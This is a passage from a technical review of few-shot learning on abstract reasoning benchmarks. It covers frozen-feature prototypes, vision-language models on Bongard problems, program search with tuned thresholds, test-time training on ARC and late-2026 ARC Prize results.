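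A result for one family may not apply to another because meta-training biases a different kind of learning when the weights stay fixed than when gradient steps change them, as Griffiths and colleagues point out. Results also may not apply across methods within a family. Gupta and colleagues used full MAML, whereas the Bongard comparisons used ANIL, which adapts only the head, so ANIL's low scores there don't conflict with MAML's success on same-different. Adapting the backbone may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this by running ANIL on the same episodes.

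Running ProtoNet and SNAIL on Gupta and colleagues' episodes would be an easy way to start comparing the families. The images, labels and backbone could stay the same. Giving all the methods the same support set at test time would also remove the main weakness of the original comparison.

Testing for a bias towards abstract concepts would also require matched control tasks, as in the tile game. Bongard-LOGO doesn't provide them, because its shape and attribute puzzles differ in many ways besides how abstract they are. With matched puzzles, a family of methods that learns poorly in general would lose accuracy on both types, while one that has particular trouble with abstract concepts would lose more on the puzzles that depend on them.

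## Large pretrained models on the same kinds of puzzle

Most of the learners so far were small and trained on puzzles from the same benchmark they were later tested on. Large pretrained models learned mainly from other data, such as photographs and web text, but they must also work out an answer from a few labelled examples. Some compare distances, some take the examples as input, and some fit weights to them. Others write down a rule, as Bongard originally asked.

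### Distances between frozen features

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, applied a plain prototype classifier to two large vision transformers, DINOv3 and MAE, without changing their weights. DINOv3 is a successor of the DINO encoder, and MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images. Both were pretrained without labels. They used the benchmarks' training puzzles only to choose which of the 24 layers would supply the embedding. They tested two image sizes, and the table gives accuracy in percent, with a range where the two sizes gave different scores.

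| Embedding | Bongard-LOGO | Bongard-OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 63.0–64.2 | 58.2–59.0 |
| MAE | 58.0–60.8 | 55.8 |
| Untrained transformer | 51.0–51.2 | 52.2–53.2 |
| Raw pixels | 49.5–49.9 | 53.5–54.3 |

DINOv3's weights were never trained on the puzzles, but at its better image size it comes within about two points of the original ProtoNet's 66.2% on Bongard-LOGO. On Bongard-OpenWorld, it scores about the same as the ProtoNet with an OpenCLIP backbone (58.3%).

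Training on the puzzles may still be useful. DINOv3 is a much larger network than the original ResNet-15, and Song and Yuan's ResNet-18 averaged 84% after training on the puzzles. Standardising the features within each puzzle might also raise the frozen scores, as it did for Raghuraman and colleagues.

The Bongard-OpenWorld result is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' similar untrained baseline, which scored only about 15% with older versions of DINO, apparently because the queries lie far from their own class. A better encoder could explain some of the gap of more than 40 points, but hardly all of it, and even raw pixels scored above 50% here. Perhaps Haim and McNamee held out different images, or the two teams scored the task differently. If the queries were the same, the way they were selected hurts prototype classifiers much less than it seemed to, and is a weaker explanation for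 SNAIL's lead on that benchmark.

### Examples in the prompt

A vision-language model (VLM) can take the whole support set as input, which makes it a memory-based learner. *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought* (2026) presents each Bongard-OpenWorld puzzle as a conversation, which gives the model much the same sequence that SNAIL received. The twelve photographs are successive user messages, the labels are the model's earlier replies, and the query is the last message.

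Bongard-OpenWorld distributes its photographs as web links, and by 2026 many of them no longer worked. Only 44 of the 200 test puzzles still had all their images, which left the experiment with 88 answers and a standard error of 4.3 points at 80% accuracy. Because of the broken links, scores from different years may cover different puzzles. This matters for close comparisons, such as the 2.6-point gap between the leaderboard's Gemini 2.0 system and people.

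Langenfeld and colleagues tested two VLMs, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on Bongard's own puzzles in two ways. In the solution task, the model received all twelve drawings and had to state the rule. In the verification task, it received the correct rule and the labelled drawings, and had to classify the two held-out drawings.

| System | Accuracy when told the rule | Rules found, out of 99 |
|---|---|---|
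| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 24 |
| GPT-4o with programs | 79.0% | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.5% | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with programs | 86.5% | 51 |
| People, on average | – | 47 |

In the task in the first column, Claude didn't have to find the concept, but it still misclassified about one drawing in six. Some of its failures on the solution task must therefore come from errors in perception or in applying a rule, rather than from failing to think of the rule.

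The system also failed on puzzle 75, where a triangle lies on the concave side of an arc. The VLMs did at least as well as people on earlier puzzles about triangles and about concavity, but the system never proposed combining the two concepts. It also failed on puzzle 46, where a triangle lies on top of a circle, and Langenfeld and colleagues suspect that the model could not perceive which shape was in front. A single score for the whole benchmark does not distinguish failures to combine concepts from failures of perception.

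Both models are now several generations old, so these numbers are a poor guide to what the best VLMs of late 2026 could do on Bongard problems.

### Programs with adjustable thresholds

The rows "with programs" refer to a system that Langenfeld and colleagues built around each VLM. The VLM first proposes twelve rules. Half the time its prompt includes the solutions to the three preceding puzzles, because Bongard arranged his collection so that later puzzles build on earlier ones. Otherwise, it includes solutions to three random puzzles.

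A second component then checks each rule. The VLM writes Python programs that should return the right label for each drawing, but leaves some numbers unset. For "elongated or compact", a program can compute how circular a figure is, but the exact cutoff is unknown in advance. The system therefore searches for the best value in 15 steps of Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next value to try. If no program labels at least 90% of the support drawings correctly, the VLM classifies by reasoning in words instead.

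This is optimisation on the support set, as in MetaOptNet, but with perhaps one or two adjustable numbers instead of a weight for every feature. A good fit is therefore much better evidence than it is for an SVM with 128 features. A program with one threshold on an irrelevant measurement would get at least nine of ten drawings right in only 10 of the 252 possible orderings, or 4%. (The risk grows when the system tries many programs, though, and it tries ten per rule.)

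With Claude, writing programs worked better than reasoning in words on puzzles about spatial relations (79.2% against 74.4%) and sameness (89.3% against 84.5%). Reasoning in words worked better on numbers (87.8% against 75.6%), because counting puzzles often require splitting a drawing into parts in an unusual way. Combining the two methods improved on programs alone in four of the five categories and tied in the other, but it improved on words alone in only three, although Langenfeld and colleagues write that the combination improved nearly every category.

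Claude's gain from 44 to 51 puzzles is also less certain than it looks, because it is two standard errors only if the two versions' results differed on at most twelve puzzles. The human average is not a very demanding standard, since the five best people averaged about 63.

Bongard's puzzles have been in print for over half a century, so the models may have encountered the solutions. To test for this, Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the positive and negative sides in the verification task, where the model already has the rule. Accuracy hardly changed, at 83.8% for Claude and 77.1% for GPT-4o. But a model that had memorised every solution would not be expected to do worse after the swap, so the result is little evidence about whether the 51 solved puzzles were memorised. Redrawing the puzzles or inventing new ones would be a better test.

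In Xu and colleagues' Bongard-Forge100k dataset, the model has to identify the rule and write a program that draws a new scene obeying it. This is a stricter test than classification, because a model that relies on an accidental cue would tend to draw scenes that have the cue but lack the concept.

### ARC and training on the test puzzle

The strongest evidence for optimisation comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, which form the support set. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by reflecting a figure or letting blocks fall. The solver then receives a new first grid, the query, and has two attempts to produce its partner. Every cell must be correct, so guessing scores practically nothing, unlike in a Bongard problem.

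*Test-time training* adjusts a model's weights to the pairs of a single puzzle before it answers. In Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, the starting point is a language model that takes the grids as text. They first fine-tuned it on artificial ARC-like puzzles. For each test puzzle, they then held out one pair at a time and trained the model to predict it from the others:

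$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_{t}\sum_{j=1}^{K}-\log P_{\theta+\phi}\big(t(y_j)\,\big|\,t(x_j),\{(t(x_k),t(y_k))\}_{k\neq j}\big)$$

Here (x_j, y_j) is one of the K pairs, and t is a change that keeps the puzzle coherent, such as rotating every grid or swapping colours. The pretrained weights θ stay fixed, and only a small set of additional weights φ changes. Three pairs and the eight ways of rotating or reflecting a square give 24 small episodes, and recolouring or reordering gives more. Akyürek and colleagues used at most 250 per puzzle, and trained a fresh φ for each one. (They also included the model's errors on the other pairs' outputs in the loss, which helped slightly.)

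The procedure resembles MAML's inner loop, except that θ wasn't trained to be a good starting point for it. The adapted model still takes the pairs as input, so the procedure adds to in-context learning rather than replacing it.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the 400 public evaluation puzzles rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. The gain is far too large to be noise, but it may not all come from the weight changes, because the higher score also includes a voting step. In that step, the model solves rotated and reflected versions of the puzzle, and the most common answers are chosen.

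On 80 puzzles, test-time training raised a smaller model's accuracy from 5% to 29%. When Akyürek and colleagues trained on each pair separately, without the other pairs in the prompt, the model solved 38% fewer puzzles. It solved 55% fewer when they left out the rotations and other changes, and 24% fewer when they shared one φ across all puzzles. So the best learner was a hybrid that used the examples both as input and as training data.

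The gain was smaller on text tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, where accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8% with ten examples per task. The model could already do many of these tasks reasonably well. On one of them, evaluating Boolean expressions, test-time training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 80.4%.

### A prototype for a rule

Haim and McNamee made a similar before-and-after comparison with an image model, and they used the same voting step throughout. They also tested an idea that extends metric-based learning from classes to rules. With E as the frozen DINOv3 encoder, they averaged the difference between the two grids of each pair:

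$$v=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[E(y_i)-E(x_i)\big]$$

The vector v is the average change that a rule makes to a grid's embedding, much as a prototype is the average of a class's members. If the rule moves every embedding by about the same amount, the embedding of the answer to a new grid x should lie near E(x) + v. In a test of this, 1,782 candidate grids from ARC were ranked by their distance to that point. The right one came first for just over 60% of queries, about twice as often as without v. However, the encoder's layer was chosen on these same puzzles, so the figure may be slightly too high. In a much larger pool of generated grids, raw pixels did about as well as the trained encoders.

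Picking an answer from a list is much easier than producing it. To produce answers, they trained a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step, on 166,503 ARC-like puzzles. One version received the complete pairs and another received only v. The table compares their accuracy with that of Akyürek and colleagues' models.

| Model | Test puzzles | Before test-time training | After |
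|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 8 billion parameters | 400 | 18.3% | 47.1% |
| Language model, 1 billion parameters | 80 | 5% | 29% |
| Diffusion model with complete pairs | 120 | 11.3% | 34.7% |
| Diffusion model with v only | 120 | 10.8% | 47.1% |

Before test-time training, the model solved about as many puzzles with the single vector v as with the 5,406 vectors that describe three complete pairs. After test-time training, the version with v solved considerably more puzzles. When both versions had trained for twice as long, its lead shrank to 2.4 points, which could be due to chance. Haim and McNamee trained each version only once, so another run might give a different gap.

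The most interesting control replaced v with zeros or with the vector from another puzzle. Without test-time training, the model copied the query or edited it wrongly. After 400 steps of test-time training, it solved about 41% of the puzzles, not far below the 47.1% with the right vector. Training the weights at test time can therefore make up for most of what the model fails to get from its input.

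Test-time training helps only when the examples are correct. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), the benefit disappeared when random outputs replaced the real ones, so the model must have been learning the rule, not just getting used to the format.

### Fitting without reading

Some ARC solvers learn about a new puzzle only through gradient steps on its example pairs. One is VARC, a vision transformer with 18 million parameters, described in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025). Its input is the query grid and a trained code for the puzzle, but not the example pairs. VARC was first trained from scratch on about 400,000 ARC pairs, most of them generated by software. It scored 54.5% on the original ARC, and combining the answers of several such models by vote gave 60.4%, about the human average.

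In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) measured how much pretraining contributes to performance. They ran VARC and TRM, a small recursive network, with five amounts of pretraining and four of test-time training. To keep the comparison fair, they used only ARC's own training puzzles, not the generated ones.

| | VARC | TRM |
|---|---|---|
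| Best score without pretraining | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| Best score with pretraining | 40.0% | 37.5% |

In the first row, VARC started from random weights and solved over a third of the puzzles after training only on the few pairs in each one, together with rotated and recoloured copies. This involves no meta-learning. Much of what VARC needs must be built into the architecture and the choice of copies, since rotating every grid trains the network to treat orientation as mostly irrelevant.

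Test-time training is also slow. The larger amount took VARC about half an hour per puzzle on a data-centre graphics card. But increasing it improved the score in all 20 comparisons, typically by five or six points. More pretraining helped less consistently. TRM always improved with more passes through the training puzzles, while VARC improved in only half the cases.

As with SNAIL and ProtoNet on photographs, one method depends on pretraining far more than another, so comparing them at a single budget could mislead. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ran each setting once and caution against reading much into small differences. These scores can be unstable. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), the same pretrained TRM scored from 3.33% to 6.67% on a harder version of ARC after minor changes to the procedure.

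### The best scores of late 2026

The ARC Prize foundation now maintains three versions of ARC. ARC-AGI-1 is the original, and ARC-AGI-2 has harder grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

Scores on the third version depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes information between the game and the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while a "provider adapter" also preserves its internal reasoning between requests. The first three score columns below come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The last column uses figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, except those for GPT-6 Astra, which come from ARC Prize.

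| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, as listed | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% | – |

The first two versions of ARC-AGI are nearly solved. Ten of the models listed since June 2026 score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so we can no longer use it to rank them. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also turned the games' mechanics into logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves.

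Both harnesses carry information forward as notes or stored reasoning rather than as new weights, so this is memory-based learning with a great deal of reasoning added. Their results indicate that the limits Akyürek and colleagues found in 2024 came from the models they tested and not, as they inferred, from in-context learning itself.

Smaller systems have also improved. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who won the 2026 ARC Prize contest, scored 91.25% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Another entry, with 76 million parameters and no pretraining on other data, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

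Writing programs remains a strong approach. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model write and test programs for each puzzle, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices, from compressing the model to reinforcement learning, rather than to any single component.

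At the other extreme, Case and Danger's system in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* searched for short programs without a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each.

Programs and neural predictions also seem less complementary than they once did. Akyürek and colleagues cite an earlier neural model that solved only 42.2% of the puzzles its program-writing counterpart could solve. With their test-time training, the share rose to 73.5%, so the two approaches had looked complementary partly because the earlier neural model was weak.

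### Familiar puzzles

Near-perfect ARC scores don't imply near-perfect scores on Bongard problems. An ARC grid converts easily into a list of numbers, and language models usually receive it as text, so they don't have to recognise anything in an image. Bongard's drawings have no such exact transcription, and describing one in words requires deciding which features matter, which is much of the puzzle.

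Earlier exposure to the puzzles is harder to rule out. ARC's public puzzles have been online for years, and Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that their base model may have trained on them. Their best combined system scored about 62% on the public set but 47.5% on a set that ARC Prize keeps hidden. They suggest that the hidden puzzles may differ more from the training data, but earlier exposure to the public puzzles would also produce a drop. Chen's result is less likely to reflect such exposure, because EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the score came from hidden puzzles in an offline test.

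Testing a model on hidden puzzles rules out memorised answers, but the model may still have been trained on puzzles of the same kind. Software can generate hundreds of thousands of ARC-like puzzles, and a company could include any number of them in a model's training data. A model trained on them would in effect be a meta-learner. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck used only small models partly because the training data of large ones are unknown. The leading scores therefore don't show whether general pretraining is enough for a model to learn abstract rules in context, or whether it needs something close to meta-training on the same type of puzzle.
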